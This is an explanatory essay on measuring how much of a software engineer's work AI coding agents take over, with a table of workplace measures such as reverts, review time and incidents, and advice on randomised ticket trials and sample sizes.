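An agent can write all the code for a change while a person decides what the change should do, checks it and repairs the damage if it fails. The port of Bun to Rust worked roughly like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. A senior engineer's skill can therefore contribute to a change even when that engineer wrote none of the code.

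A company that wants to know how much of the job an agent does should record, for each change, who chose the task, settled the design, wrote the code, approved it and fixed any later problems. If the agent only wrote the code, the 80% figure measures only its share of the code. If engineers also stop correcting its designs and its changes cause no extra problems, it has taken over more of the work, although a person is still responsible for the result.

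There are some signs of this shift. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. But an average of 3.3 could mean that most sessions need a few interventions, or that many need none and some need dozens. Only sessions with no interventions are comparable to giving an engineer a ticket and getting back a finished change.

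### Workplace measures that bear on parity

A company could test parity with records that it mostly keeps already:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided completion | Share of assigned tickets that the agent finishes without hints or repairs | Engineers may give it only the easy tickets |
| Review time | Minutes that people spend reading, testing and commenting | It falls if reviewers approve changes without reading them |
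| Reverts | Share of merged changes that the team undoes within 90 days | Teams may patch a bad change instead of undoing it |
| Later defects | Bugs traced to the change that caused them, over at least six months | Recent changes have had less time to reveal bugs |
| Incidents | Outages and data losses traced to a change, with the harm they did | They are too rare for a short trial |
| New repositories | All of these measures on the agent's first tickets in a codebase | Notes from earlier work may make the code familiar |

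The company should assign suitable tickets to agents or engineers at random, before anyone has tried them. Random assignment prevents people from sending the easy work to the agent and avoids the problem in METR's second trial, where developers chose which tasks to submit. If an engineer has to step in to complete one of the agent's tickets, the ticket counts as a failure for the agent, and the engineer's time counts as part of the agent's cost.

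Review time is hard to measure because most tools record only when a review began and ended, not how long someone spent reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but some of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue. Reviewers could log the minutes they spend on a random sample of changes, and a second engineer could review part of the sample in depth to find faults the first reviewer missed.

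Comparing revert rates requires many changes. If a company reverts 2% of its engineers' changes and 3% of the agent's, it needs about 3,800 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in He's study produced that many pull requests in slightly more than a month, but a small team could need years.

Serious incidents are even rarer. An agent that causes none in 1,000 changes could have a true rate of one in 400, far worse than the rate for engineers who cause one in several thousand. Companies could get more data by pooling their records or by counting near misses, such as a dangerous change that a reviewer caught just before the merge.

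Results from unfamiliar repositories matter most for the claim about novel codebases, and a company can collect them when it buys another company or first opens an old system to agents. It could split the first 30 tickets at random between the agent and senior engineers from other teams, who would be equally new to the code. A trial on one repository would reveal only a very large difference, but a company that ran one on every such system would gradually build the sample of private codebases that benchmarks lack.
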